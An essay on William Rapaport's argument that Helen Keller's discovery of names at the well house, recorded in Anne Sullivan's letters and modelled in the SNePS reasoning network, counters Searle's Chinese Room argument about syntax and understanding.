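# William Rapaport's argument that Helen Keller escaped from a Chinese Room

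## The Chinese Room and Rapaport's theory of how symbols get meaning

William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, holds that a computer can learn to understand language the way Helen Keller did. Keller (1880–1968), an American author and lecturer, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. As a child she copied words that her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled into her hand, without knowing that they were words. She realized this when Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one hand while water ran over the other. Rapaport regards her as a counterexample to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the Berkeley philosopher John Searle published in 1980 to show that a computer does not understand anything just by running a program.

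Rapaport makes this argument in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), which began as a draft in about 1992. He discussed the draft in a seminar at Buffalo in spring 1993 and put a version into a technical report in 1996. The journal *Minds and Machines* received the final text in August 2006 and published it online on 20 February 2007, in a volume dated 2006. Rapaport has cited the paper under both years.

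### Searle's argument

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the view, which he called "strong AI", that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was the work of Roger Schank at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear the story will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs gave the same sort of answer using stored information about restaurants.

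Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese, so Chinese writing looks like meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third batch with more rules, which tell him what Chinese shapes to hand back in response to the ones he receives. He can follow all the rules by looking at shapes alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the sheets he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

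He also answers questions about stories in English, and from the outside the two sets of answers are equally good. But he knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which symbol to put after which. He follows the program and turns the right input into the right output without understanding any Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either, or at least the program is not what makes it understand. Searle explains this by saying that the symbols in a program have "only a syntax but no semantics".

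Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, sets the reasoning out as an argument in four lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. A computer program is purely syntactic.
2. Thinking involves semantics.
3. Syntax does not suffice for semantics.
4. Therefore no purely syntactic program can think.

The room supports line 3, which Rapaport denies, because it is supposed to be a case with all of the syntax and none of the semantics. Rapaport also finds a second argument in Searle, that thinking is biological and programs are not. This is a stronger claim than Searle needed in 1980. Searle granted that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he left open whether something with a different chemistry might think too. He denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

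### The Systems Reply and the Robot Reply

Searle had presented the example to people working in artificial intelligence and collected their responses. According to the Systems Reply, which he associated with Berkeley, the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he is part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorizes the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside the man, but he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either. He added that if input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, since at some level of description it also processes information.

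The computer scientist John McCarthy was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) called the man Mr. Hyde and the Chinese conversation process in his head Dr. Jekyll. He wrote that everyone will agree that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. McCarthy identified a real gap in Searle's reasoning, because the step from "the man does not understand" to "nothing in the man understands" needs its own argument. But his distinction is not evidence that Jekyll understands Chinese, and Searle had complained that defenders of the Systems Reply simply insisted that the system understands.

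The Robot Reply, which Searle associated with Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can move about, hammer nails and do something very much like perceiving. According to the reply, such a robot would have genuine understanding. Searle answered that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that thinking is not just a matter of manipulating symbols, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He also argued that the man in the room could do the robot's computing. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives would then come from the camera, and some of those he hands out would drive the motors, but he wouldn't know this, and the symbols would still mean nothing to him.

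### Who in the room has to understand?

Rapaport sides with the Systems Reply, and his argument draws on a 1959 description of a man in a box by the logician Hartley Rogers. The man, L, has a desk, pencils, paper and a finite list of explicit instructions, P. He receives numbers through one slot and sends out his results through another. Rogers named the whole arrangement M, and he identified M, not L, with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Searle's room is the same arrangement with Chinese sentences in place of numbers.

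On this model, Rapaport distinguishes the program, the processor and the system. The program is a static text that does nothing on its own, the processor carries it out, and the system is the processor carrying out the program. Searle-in-the-room (the man in the story, not the philosopher) has the job of a computer's central processing unit, and nobody thinks that a central processing unit must know what it is doing for the computer to do it. Likewise, it is a person who understands English, not the person's brain. In his 2000 paper, Rapaport imagined a Chinese speaker's brain protesting that it just fires neurons and has no idea what this has to do with Chinese.

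If that is right, the man's honest report that he understands nothing does not settle whether the system understands. This holds even if he memorizes the rules, so long as one still distinguishes him from the process he carries out. But it does not show that the system understands, and Rapaport still has to explain where its meanings would come from. On the Robot Reply, he agrees with Searle that a robot's sensors would deliver only more symbols, but he argues that symbols are all any thinking being ever gets, so they must be enough.

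### Turning semantics into syntax

Rapaport's argument rests on his theory of syntactic semantics, which starts from a distinction in Morris's *Foundations of the theory of signs* (1938). Morris defined syntactics as the study of the relations of signs to signs, and semantics as the study of the relations between signs and the objects to which they apply. Rapaport restates this in terms of sets, so that syntax concerns relations among the members of one set and semantics concerns relations between two sets. On this definition, grammar is only one kind of syntax. It is also a syntactic fact that "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms, because synonymy relates words to words. This is a broad use of "syntax", and Jason Ford later objected that Rapaport and Searle do not mean the same thing by the term.

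Rapaport's first thesis is that a thinker, human or computer, can merge a set of symbols with the set of their meanings and treat the result as a single syntactic system. Rapaport (2018) derives this in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, using a set SYN of symbols and a set SEM of meanings. For example, suppose a thinker has two words, and let TREE and BIRD be whatever in the thinker's head stands for trees and birds.

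- SYN = {"tree", "bird"}, the internal representatives of the two words. One relation among them is having the same number of letters.
- SEM = {TREE, BIRD}, the internal representatives of the things. One relation among them is that a BIRD perches in a TREE.
- R = {("tree", TREE), ("bird", BIRD)}, the links from words to meanings.

Each pair in R has one member in SYN and the other in SEM. R is therefore a relation between two sets, and by definition it is semantic. Now form the union

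U = SYN ∪ SEM = {"tree", "bird", TREE, BIRD}.

Both members of each pair now belong to U, so R is a relation among the members of a single set and is syntactic by the same definition. The pairs stay the same, but the semantic links become syntactic exactly when one studies U instead of studying SYN and SEM separately.

A program that works on SYN alone can only compare words with other words, but one that works on U can go from "tree" to TREE, find that a BIRD perches there, and go back to the word "bird" by following links between items it stores. A program can therefore link words to their meanings purely by manipulating symbols, as long as it stores both. Rapaport gives a human example from the psychologist Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed that people represent numbers as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental number line. All three are patterns in the same kind of neurons,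 yet people use the number line to interpret the words and numerals.

The argument depends mostly on the proviso. The union of two words with an actual tree and an actual bird is also a set, and R again becomes "syntactic" by definition, but no program can operate on a tree in a field. Rapaport recognized in 2000 that forming a union does not bring meanings into the mind and that he needed a separate argument that they are there. His second thesis, internalism, supplies it.

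### Internalism

Internalism is the claim that a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of outside things. When a child learns the word "tree" from someone who points at one and says the word, light from the tree reaches the child's retina and sets off activity in the visual cortex, while the sound sets off activity in the auditory cortex. According to Rapaport, the child connects these two patterns of nerve activity, so the connection lies entirely within the brain. Touching the tree only adds an internal tactile image. An observer who claims to see both the child and the tree also has only images of them.

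Rapaport's evidence is a version of the argument from illusion, which readers can try for themselves. If you look at a small light about ten feet away, first with one eye closed and then with the other, the light appears to shift a little against its surroundings. If you cross your eyes, you see two lights. Since there is only one light, he infers that you directly see internal images of it. He accepts that the light exists and that it causes the images.

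The experiment shows that how the light looks depends on the viewer. It may not show that people see images instead of lights, and philosophers who think that we see objects themselves, from one position or another, will reject that conclusion. Rapaport expects many readers to disagree, and he replies that if people do stand in direct relations to outside things, a computer could too. That may be true, but it repeats the Robot Reply. It would save the claim that computers can understand by giving up the claim that syntax is enough.

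### Where understanding stops

The third thesis is that understanding is recursive: we understand one domain in terms of another that we already understand. Rapaport's example is a textbook on language processing that explains English sentences by translating them into formulas of logic, explains the formulas in terms of a database, and takes the database to represent the real world. This explanation seems to assume that we understand the real world directly. Such a chain has to end somewhere (or go round in a circle, which Rapaport would treat as one big domain). We have to understand the last domain in terms of itself, and he thinks this can only mean knowing how to manipulate its symbols, as someone may understand a formal system by being able to construct proofs in it. He calls this syntactic understanding.

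Rapaport also thinks understanding comes in degrees. He never studied the rules for Library of Congress catalog numbers, but by using them to find books he worked out that one letter marks a subject category, another is usually the first letter of the author's last name, and the final numeral is usually the year of publication. The more such connections he made, the better he understood the numbers. On this view, Searle-in-the-room should be able to make the same progress with his squiggles.

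Searle would answer that the man in the room is already as skilled with the symbols as anyone could be, and still understands none of them. He and Rapaport seem to disagree mainly about whether skill with symbols can amount to understanding at the bottom of the chain. Rapaport's theory requires that it can, and if so, the Chinese Room no longer proves that syntax is insufficient for understanding. The library example does not settle this, because Rapaport already knew about books, authors and years.

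### Is the system as closed as a dictionary?

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gives the best-known version of this difficulty. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless string of symbols to another without ever learning what anything meant. Codebreakers manage something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and that any purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. Rapaport's merged set U seems to be too, since its items connect only to one another.

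Rapaport makes two replies. First, dictionaries can contain pictures, so they need not consist of words alone. Second, and more importantly, the brain is itself such a closed system. Everything we perceive and think is a pattern of neuron firings in a single network. A description of that network by itself would be purely syntactic, yet the network's syntax gives us our understanding of language and the world. If this implies that meanings depend on the whole network, or that more than one interpretation fits it, Rapaport accepts the implication.

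Harnad's own remedy is similar in that it also relies on representations inside the head. He proposed to ground elementary symbols such as "horse" in two kinds of sensory representation: analog copies of what reaches the senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish horses from everything else. Harnad calls these nonsymbolic because their shape depends on the thing they represent, whereas the shape of the word "horse" is arbitrary. Rapaport would count them as further members of U, and therefore as syntactic, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a symbol.

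The comparison with the brain does defeat the objection in one form, that no closed system can understand anything, since brains are closed and people understand things. But a brain is closed in a weaker sense than a dictionary. Although you cannot get outside your own neuron firings to inspect a tree, light from the tree causes some of those firings, while a printed dictionary stays the same whatever is in front of it. A reviewer of the 2000 paper similarly pointed out that a representation is *of* something, which implicitly brings the outside world back in. Rapaport answered that these links are merely causal and can be left out when explaining what role a representative plays for the thinker. This is a reasonable account of how someone gets from the word "tree" to the concept TREE, but it does not explain what makes TREE a concept of trees.

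Searle would also deny that the brain's syntax produces understanding. He agreed that brains understand, but he attributed this to their causal powers, not to the pattern of their firing. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network reproduces the whole pattern, but according to Searle neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Rapaport's reply assumes that syntax is enough for understanding, which Searle used this example to deny. The reply establishes that people also face the dictionary problem and somehow overcome it, but not that they do so by syntax alone.

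## What Keller and Sullivan recorded about how Keller learned words

Rapaport takes nearly all his evidence about Keller from one book, *The Story of My Life*. Keller wrote her account of her childhood from memory in her early twenties. Her editor, John Albert Macy, added a selection of letters Sullivan wrote during her first year as Keller's teacher, usually within days of the events they describe. The book came out in 1903, and Rapaport cites a 1905 edition.

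Sullivan sent the letters to Sophia Hopkins, a matron at the Perkins Institution for the Blind in Boston, where Sullivan had been a pupil. In autumn 1887 Sullivan also wrote a short account of her work for the institution's annual report. Keller published her own story twice. *My Story* appeared in *The Youth's Companion* on 4 January 1894, and the magazine stated that she had written it at the age of twelve without help. Her later memoir began as a magazine serial. Its first part, *The Story Of My Life, Part 1* (Keller 1902), appeared in April 1902, fifteen years after Sullivan's arrival.

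Rapaport trusts Sullivan's letters more than Keller's memoir because Sullivan wrote them as the events happened. He compares this to trusting the Chinese speaker outside the Chinese Room over the man inside it.

### Before Sullivan came

According to Keller, she could say "How d'ye" at six months, and one day she said "tea, tea, tea" plainly. After her illness in February 1882 she stopped speaking, except that she kept saying "wah-wah" for water until she learned to spell the word.

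Rapaport thinks it significant that this word, "water", was the one in the well-house episode. He is more cautious about how much a six-month-old understands. His son could say only "da-da-da" at that age, and he reckons that at least half of any conversation depends on the hearer's interpretation. But Keller fell ill at nineteen months, when children often do use words. At about that age, Rapaport's son used "zipper" and "wait" correctly and could tell a neighbour's child to shut up.

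Rapaport cites the philosopher Justin Leiber on the same point. In *Helen Keller as Cognitive Scientist* (1996), Leiber noted that Keller had linguistic knowledge and abilities both before her illness and immediately after it. He also discussed the suspicion that Keller was a kind of symbol-crunching machine that could not mean what she said. Keller had a human brain and body and passed the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can converse like a person, so Leiber thought the suspicion came from an extreme prejudice against the test.

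If "wah-wah" survived, Keller had kept a link between a word and a thing for five years before anyone spelled to her. But the evidence is late. In the 1894 article, Keller wrote that she forgot everything from before the illness except her mother's love, and that her voice soon fell silent. She did not mention "wah-wah" there, and neither did Sullivan in her letters of spring 1887. Keller may have heard about the word from her family.

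There is much better evidence for the signs she invented. Keller remembered that she shook her head for "no", nodded for "yes", pulled people for "come" and pushed them for "go". When she wanted bread, she imitated cutting and buttering it, and for ice cream she pretended to work the freezer and shivered. To suggest hunting for guinea-fowl eggs, she put her doubled hands on the ground, and her playmate Martha Washington always understood. She noticed that other people talked with their mouths. She tried moving her own lips, and when this didn't work, she kicked and screamed until exhausted.

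Sullivan saw such signs within minutes of arriving. Keller felt Sullivan's bag, found the keyhole and made the sign of turning a key. Sullivan pointed to a trunk and made Keller's sign for eating, and Keller ran downstairs to tell her mother by signs that there was candy in the trunk. A week later, while she and Sullivan were living apart from the family in a garden house, Keller kept touching her cheek, her sign for her mother, and shaking her head sadly.

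Rapaport asks whether these signs could have been empty rituals that happened to inform other people. He takes the idea from a science-fiction story by Robert Sheckley, in which villagers perform a religious dance whose steps turn out to prepare for a spaceship landing. He rejects this possibility because Keller could not have satisfied her needs or managed complicated tasks that way. The cheek sign supports his view, since she used it for someone who was not there. So Keller was already using some things to stand for others before her first lesson.

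### The first month of spelling

Sullivan arrived on Thursday, 3 March 1887, and gave the first lesson the next day. She handed Keller a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her palm. Keller remembered enjoying the finger game, getting the letters right and running down to show her mother. Sullivan described a less smooth lesson in her letter of 6 March. Keller copied the letters, but when Sullivan took the doll, meaning to give it back once Keller had spelled the word, Keller lost her temper and Sullivan had to hold her in a chair. Sullivan then fetched some cake, spelled "c-a-k-e", and gave it to Keller once she had made the letters. Keller got the doll back the same way, although Sullivan had to add the last "l".

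Keller later called this spelling "monkey-like imitation" and wrote that she had not known that words existed. Rapaport considers this a wonderful description of pure syntax. He reads her remark that she "made the letters for doll" as *de re*, meaning that it describes her action in an observer's terms. A *de dicto* description, in her own terms at the time, would be that she was only moving her fingers. Similarly, as a small child, Rapaport heard his parents say "inotherwords" and took it for one word. An adult could have said that he had just heard three words, but he could not have said so himself.

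On Saturday Sullivan tried a new word, "card", with a sewing card. Keller spelled "c-a", stopped to think, then made her sign for eating and pushed Sullivan towards the door to go down for cake. Sullivan attributed this to association and did not believe Keller had any idea that "cake" was the thing's name. Rapaport argues that she did have the idea, but only *de re*: the spelling was in fact the name of cake, and it made her think of cake, but she had no concept of a name. He and Sullivan essentially agree about what Keller could do but disagree about whether to call it knowing a name.

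Sullivan then spelled "d-o-l-l" and began looking for the doll, and Keller pointed downstairs. Rapaport counts this too as linking a word with an object. It is weak evidence, because Sullivan explained in the same letter that Keller followed all her movements by touch and knew from them what Sullivan was looking for.

Over the next two weeks Sullivan recorded several more words, but wrote on 11 March that Keller did not know how to use them or "that everything has a name". Two days later Keller could spell the right word without hesitation when Sullivan gave her the object. On 20 March Sullivan reported that Keller had trouble with "mug" and "milk". Keller pointed to the mug when she spelled "milk", and made her sign for pouring or drinking when she spelled "mug".

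Sullivan used to reward Keller's correct spelling with bits of cake. In her letter of 28 March, she wrote that she had left the cake off the table that day, and that Keller noticed and asked for it with her old sign. Keller had been able to spell "cake" for more than three weeks, but Sullivan remarked that it did not occur to her to spell it now. Keller had spelled words to get things when Sullivan required it, but still used signs when she wanted something herself.

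By 31 March Keller knew 18 nouns and 3 verbs: doll, mug, pin, key, dog, hat, cup, box, water, milk, candy, eye, finger, toe, head, cake, baby, mother, sit, stand and walk. Sullivan put a cross beside eye, finger, toe and head to show that Keller had asked for those words herself. On 1 April Keller learned eight more words (knife, fork, spoon, saucer, tea, papa, bed and run), bringing the total to 25 nouns and 4 verbs.

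Sullivan gave this list in her letter of 3 April, in which she also wrote that Keller had "no idea as yet what the spelling means". Rapaport quotes the remark without "as yet" and finds it puzzling given the list. Sullivan was writing about more than the lessons. She had started to spell into Keller's hand everything they did all day long, and Keller did not yet follow this running commentary. Still, Sullivan had twice written that Keller did not know that things have names, even though a child who asks for the word for her toe seems close to knowing this.

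### The well-house episode

Sullivan described the morning of 5 April in a letter she began that day. While Keller was washing, she wanted to know the name for water, and Sullivan spelled it for her. After breakfast it occurred to Sullivan that the new word might help with the mug and milk problem. She took Keller out to the pump, had her hold her mug under the spout, and spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into her free hand while cold water filled the mug and ran over the hand holding it. Keller dropped the mug and stood as if transfixed. She spelled "water" several times, dropped to the ground and asked for its name, pointed to the pump and the trellis, and then asked for Sullivan's name. Sullivan spelled "teacher". All the way back to the house Keller learned the name of everything she touched. Sullivan wrote that within a few hours Keller had added thirty words to her vocabulary, among them "door",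 "open", "shut", "give", "go" and "come".

Keller recalled a morning when Sullivan tried to teach her that "m-u-g" was mug and "w-a-t-e-r" was water, but she kept confusing the two. Later, Sullivan put a rag doll in Keller's lap beside her new doll and tried to show her that "d-o-l-l" applied to both. Keller lost patience, smashed the new doll on the floor and felt no regret. They then walked to the well house, where someone was drawing water. Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under the spout and spelled "water" into the other, first slowly, then fast. Keller felt "a misty consciousness as of something forgotten" and then knew that "w-a-t-e-r" meant the "cool something" flowing over her hand. When she got back, she found the broken doll, tried to put it together and felt sorry for the first time.

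Sullivan wrote another version for the Perkins report, leaving out both the mug and the confusion. In this version, Keller tapped her hand to have "water" repeated, then made the word herself with a radiant face. When the nurse came in with Keller's baby sister, Sullivan put Keller's hand on the child and spelled "baby" for her to copy, whereas in the letter Keller had spelled it herself. In *My Story*, Keller wrote that Sullivan had spent all morning trying to teach her that the mug and the *milk* in it had different names, and that she held the mug under the spout.

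### How far the accounts can be trusted

In 1894 Keller remembered the same confusion as Sullivan, and "water" first replaced "milk" in the memoir, so "milk" is very probably right. Rapaport knew of the earlier version and also preferred "milk", though he suggests that "wah-wah" might lie behind the change. He dates the quarrel over "mug" and "water" to about 20 March, when Sullivan first reported the problem with "milk", whereas Keller placed it on the same day as the well-house episode, but earlier in the day. Both may be right, since Sullivan was still trying to clear up the confusion on 5 April.

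The 1894 article agrees with Sullivan's letter but does not independently confirm it. Keller had lived with Sullivan for years, and she sometimes mentions in the memoir that a story came from Sullivan. She describes her discovery that everything has a name in almost the same words as Sullivan's letters. She also warns at the start of the memoir that "fact and fancy look alike" across so many years. If Sullivan's list is right, some of Keller's details are wrong. Keller counts "mother" and "father" among the words she learned on 5 April, but Sullivan had listed "mother" by 31 March and "papa" on 1 April.

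The letters are better evidence, but Macy edited them for the book, joining extracts with his own words, and Sullivan changed some of her phrasing. She also tended to describe events as turning points. When Keller learned to obey, Sullivan wrote on 20 March that "a miracle has happened" and that the light of understanding had shone on her pupil's mind. She counted the discovery of names as the second great step. But she complained to Hopkins on 10 April about a Boston newspaper report that Keller was "already talking fluently", so she was not trying to exaggerate.

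The hardest problem in the letters is that Sullivan listed "water" among the words Keller knew on 31 March but called it new on 5 April. Sullivan may have forgotten her list, Keller may have forgotten the word, or Sullivan may have meant by "knew" only that Keller could spell the word when she met the thing. Sullivan had already spelled "water" to Keller at the washstand that morning, before they went to the well house.

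That exchange raises a further difficulty, because Keller asked for the name of water before she had supposedly discovered that things have names. Rapaport answers that this might be another *de re* description, and that perhaps Keller wanted the finger movements that went with washing. But when he quotes the letter, he omits the next sentence, where Sullivan explained that Keller asked for the name of anything by pointing to it and patting Sullivan's hand. So this was a habit, and the four crossed words on the list suggest that it was at least several days old. The gesture could still be a request for the finger movements that go with a thing, but it is much harder to read as a misunderstanding over one morning's wash.

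His other errors matter less. He places the first "cake" lesson on the day Sullivan arrived, dates the list of twelve words Keller knew to 20 March instead of 28 March, and prints "paper" instead of "papa".

### What was new on 5 April?

Keller had been linking spellings to things for a month. She could spell the right word for an object, had spelled words to get cake and a doll, and had asked for words she didn't know. Rapaport points out that linking "water" to water was the same kind of step as these earlier ones, and that Sullivan was only trying to reinforce something she had already taught. This leaves the question of why linking "water" to water changed so much for Keller.

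His main answer is that Keller already understood language *de re*, using names without knowing that they were names, and came to understand it *de dicto* at the well house, when she gained the idea of a name. He models this as a change in a computer's network of beliefs. He also suggests that "mug" and "milk" may both have meant to her the whole event of drinking a liquid from a mug. If so, she learned at the well house that such events have parts, and that each part has its own word.

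The second suggestion explains the mug and milk trouble well, especially Sullivan's account of 5 April, in which Keller acted out drinking whenever she spelled either word. On 20 March Sullivan had described something more like Keller swapping the two words. Rapaport calls the well house a controlled experiment, with water in the mug instead of milk. But Keller was still holding a mug with liquid in it, so the parts of the event were no easier to tell apart than before, except that she felt the water on her skin. He concludes from her memoir that the mug did not get in the way, but the memoir's account leaves the mug out. Mugs and milk were also a small part of her vocabulary. She could spell a word for each object that Sullivan put in her hand, and she had asked separately about her eye, finger, toe and head. It is hard to see what whole events those words would have stood for.

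The *de re* and *de dicto* answer fits more of the record, but nobody could observe what Keller had in mind, so the change has to be inferred from her behavior. Macy wrote that there was no way of discovering what ideas Keller had before she learned language, since she could not remember. One change in her behavior was in how she asked for things. On 28 March she asked for cake with a gesture, but by 10 April she was dropping each of her signs as soon as she had a word to replace it. She was also asking for the name of everything, wherever she went. One would expect this behavior if she had realized what the spellings were for.

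Sullivan's counts give another sign, though it is less clear than the story of the well house would suggest:

| Date in 1887 | Words Keller knew |
|---|---|
| 28 March | 12 names of objects |
| 31 March | 18 nouns and 3 verbs |
| 1 April | 25 nouns and 4 verbs |
| 5 April | about 30 more within a few hours |
| 24 April | more than 100 |
| 22 May | about 300 |
| 19 June | 400, not counting many proper nouns |
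| End of August | 625 |

Keller took a month to learn her first 29 words and then learned thirty in a few hours, but her learning had already sped up before that. The number of nouns she knew doubled in the four days before 1 April, and she learned eight words on that day alone. This, together with the words she asked for, makes it likely that the change began in the last week of March and that what happened at the well house completed it. Some of the later growth may also come from a change in teaching, because on 10 April Sullivan decided to give up regular lessons and talk into Keller's hand in whole sentences, as people talk to a baby.

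Keller's grasp of language was still incomplete on 5 April. Nearly three weeks later she was still using single words as sentences, such as "milk" with a gesture to mean that she wanted more milk. She didn't start using pronouns of her own accord until October.

Even the discovery that everything has a name may have been narrower than it sounds. Some weeks after the well house, Sullivan put slips of card printed with words in raised letters on the objects they named. Keller remembered understanding them quickly, but Sullivan wrote in the Perkins report that Keller did not at first grasp that the label stood for the thing. Sullivan had to put Keller's finger on each raised letter while making the same letter in her hand, and Keller learned the whole alphabet in a day. Then Sullivan had her touch "cat" in a primer and spelled it at the same time, and Keller caught the idea at once. Perhaps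 she had just not recognized the bumps on the card as letters. Or perhaps she had learned at the pump that everything has a *spelling in the hand*, and had to extend this to print.

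## What Keller learned: the idea of a name, modelled in a computer

Rapaport argues that Keller learned at the well house that some things in her world, the finger-spellings, were names of other things. Until then, a spelling may have been just another thing she felt with her hand, like a doll. He points out that both the word and the water reached her by touch at the pump, and suggests that at first she could not tell words from other objects.

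Once Keller had the idea of a name, she could divide what was in her mind into words and the things they named. Rapaport calls this partitioning her mental network, though the two parts overlap because a word is also a thing that one can think about and name. The partition connects Keller to his theory that symbols inside one system can supply their own semantics. All her symbols were still internal, but she now knew that some of them stood for others. Rapaport holds that symbols have meaning if, and only if, they belong to a large network divided in this way. Keller's case is meant to support the claim that belonging to such a network is enough for symbols to have meaning, which Searle denies.

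### SNePS and Cassie

Rapaport models the change with SNePS, a reasoning program that Stuart Shapiro and his research group developed at Buffalo. It stores beliefs in a network of nodes joined by labelled arrows, or arcs. A node stands for a word, a concept or a whole proposition, and the arcs show how the parts of a proposition fit together. For example, the node for the proposition that humans are mammals has an arc labelled "subclass" to the concept of humans and another labelled "superclass" to the concept of mammals. The researchers treat the network as the mind of an agent, Cassie. She believes a proposition if its node is marked as true; otherwise, she is only thinking about it.

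Cassie can have beliefs about anything that has a node, but not about arcs. In the example she has a belief about humans and mammals but none about subclasses. The arc labels are for human readers. Rapaport illustrates this with a Japanese-speaking version of Cassie, whose designers put Japanese words at the nodes but kept English labels on the arcs. Arbitrary strings would have worked equally well, though the English labels seem to give the agent information. For the same reason, he gives his concept nodes numbers, such as b3. Many programmers would write WATER instead, and might then read more into the node than the program contains.

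### "Water is wet", before and after

In this model, Keller's belief that water is wet consists of three entries before the episode at the well house. "Called" is short here for a longer predicate in Rapaport's notation.

- Called(b3, "water"): the concept b3 goes with the word "water".
- Called(b4, "wet"): the concept b4 goes with the word "wet".
- Is(b3, b4): b3 has the property b4.

Each "Called" entry is a node with two arcs. One, labelled "object", leads to the concept, and the other, labelled "name", leads to the word. To put the third entry into English, the program finds the word at the end of b3's "name" arc, does the same for b4, and prints "water is wet". So Cassie uses the word "water" correctly. But because "name" is only an arc label, she cannot think that "water" is a name.

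She cannot even express the first two entries properly. Rapaport tries several ways of turning such entries into English. One produces "Humans is humans", and another produces "this is wet", which sounds like a remark about dampness when it should be about a word.

After the well house, the network keeps the old entries and gains a new concept, b5, with three more:

- Called(b5, "name"): the concept b5 goes with the word "name".
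- Possession("water", b3, b5): "water" is b3's b5, or in plain English, "water" is water's name.
- Possession("wet", b4, b5): "wet" is b4's name.

The "possession" format represents any statement of the form "x is y's z", such as "Frank is Bill's father". The concept of being a name now has its own node, so Cassie can have beliefs about it and can say that "water" is water's name. Rapaport describes this as promoting the arc label to a node. He uses it to make precise the difference between using a name *de re* and knowing *de dicto* that it is a name.

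The step from the first network to the second takes a single rule: if something is called y, then y is its name. In symbols:

for all x and y, Called(x, y) ⇒ Called(b5, "name") and Possession(y, x, b5).

If x is b3 and y is "water", the rule produces the belief that "water" is water's name. It does the same for every other word Cassie has, including "name" itself. This fits how suddenly the episode happened, since one new rule changes the status of a whole vocabulary at once.

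Rapaport also gives a variant in which the relation has no name to begin with. Children form many concepts before they have words for them, and Sullivan observed that with Keller the idea always came before the word. The variant is:

for all x and y, Called(x, y) ⇒ Possession(y, x, something-or-other).

Cassie now believes that "water" is the something-or-other of water, and that "wet" has the same relation to wetness. When somebody later tells her the word for this relation, she only has to add Called(something-or-other, "name").

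The variant fits Keller better than the first rule does. "Name" is not among the words that Sullivan listed or quoted up to the day of the well house, and Keller asked for names by patting Sullivan's hand. Rapaport writes that Keller also learned "the name of naming", but the word lists do not support this.

Rapaport suggests that Cassie might work out the word for herself. If "water" is water's something-or-other, and "water" is also water's name, then perhaps a something-or-other is a name. SNePS can withdraw this guess if it proves wrong. But Cassie can make the guess only if she already has a familiar concept of a name, so she would be matching two concepts, not acquiring the familiar one.

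### What the model leaves out

The model shows how an agent could store the belief that "water" is a name, but not how anyone comes to have that belief, because Rapaport wrote the rule by hand and left the learning of such rules to future research. He hints that the learning might start from the fact that Cassie must use the word "water" to say anything about water, so the link between word and concept is there for her to notice. By contrast, she can call a ball red without using the word "property". He thinks this may be why most people have a theory of names and few besides cognitive scientists have a theory of properties. He says that whether Cassie could notice the link is a matter for empirical investigation.

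Cassie's "before" network already separates words from things, because a "name" arc in the model always leads to a word. Yet Rapaport describes Keller's mind before the well house as an unstructured network of associations. His model therefore represents someone who already treats words differently from things and then becomes able to think about the difference. If Keller could not tell words from other objects, she had to take an earlier and probably harder step, which the model does not cover.

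Keller said she learned that *everything* has a name, and she at once began asking about things she had no words for. The rule also fails to capture this part of her discovery, which shows most clearly in her behavior, because it applies only when Cassie already has a word for a thing. It doesn't lead Cassie to infer that a thing without a word has a name too, or to ask for that name. She would also need the belief that for every x there is some y that is x's name, and a goal of finding out what y is. These may not be hard to add, since an earlier SNePS program could already ask questions when it lacked a fact it needed.

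A better program might fill these gaps, but Jason Ford has a more fundamental objection. He considers the model irrelevant unless the learner's experience already means something to her.

### Naming a thing without wanting it

Rapaport still has to explain why the idea of a name matters so much. He finds a possible answer in *In the Beginning Was the "Name"* (1985), by the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had led a project at Columbia that taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim. Terrace's group analysed about 20,000 of Nim's sign combinations and found from videotapes that Nim mostly signed when a teacher urged him to, and often copied what the teacher had just signed. Terrace came to think that the debate over whether apes can form sentences had overlooked a more basic skill, referring to things by name.

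Naming, in Terrace's sense, is using a sign for a thing just to let someone else know that you have noticed it. An animal can learn to produce the right sign in return for food, but Terrace believed that only humans name things in this sense. His example is a girl of seventeen months who picked up a toy cow, put it on a table and said "cow" to her mother. She was not asking for the cow, because she already had it. Rapaport calls this T-naming, after Terrace.

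Terrace also thought that grammar depends on naming. Someone who only wants to ask for things can do so with a few words in any order, plus pointing and looking. Word order starts to matter when people want to tell each other how one thing relates to another, or what happened yesterday.

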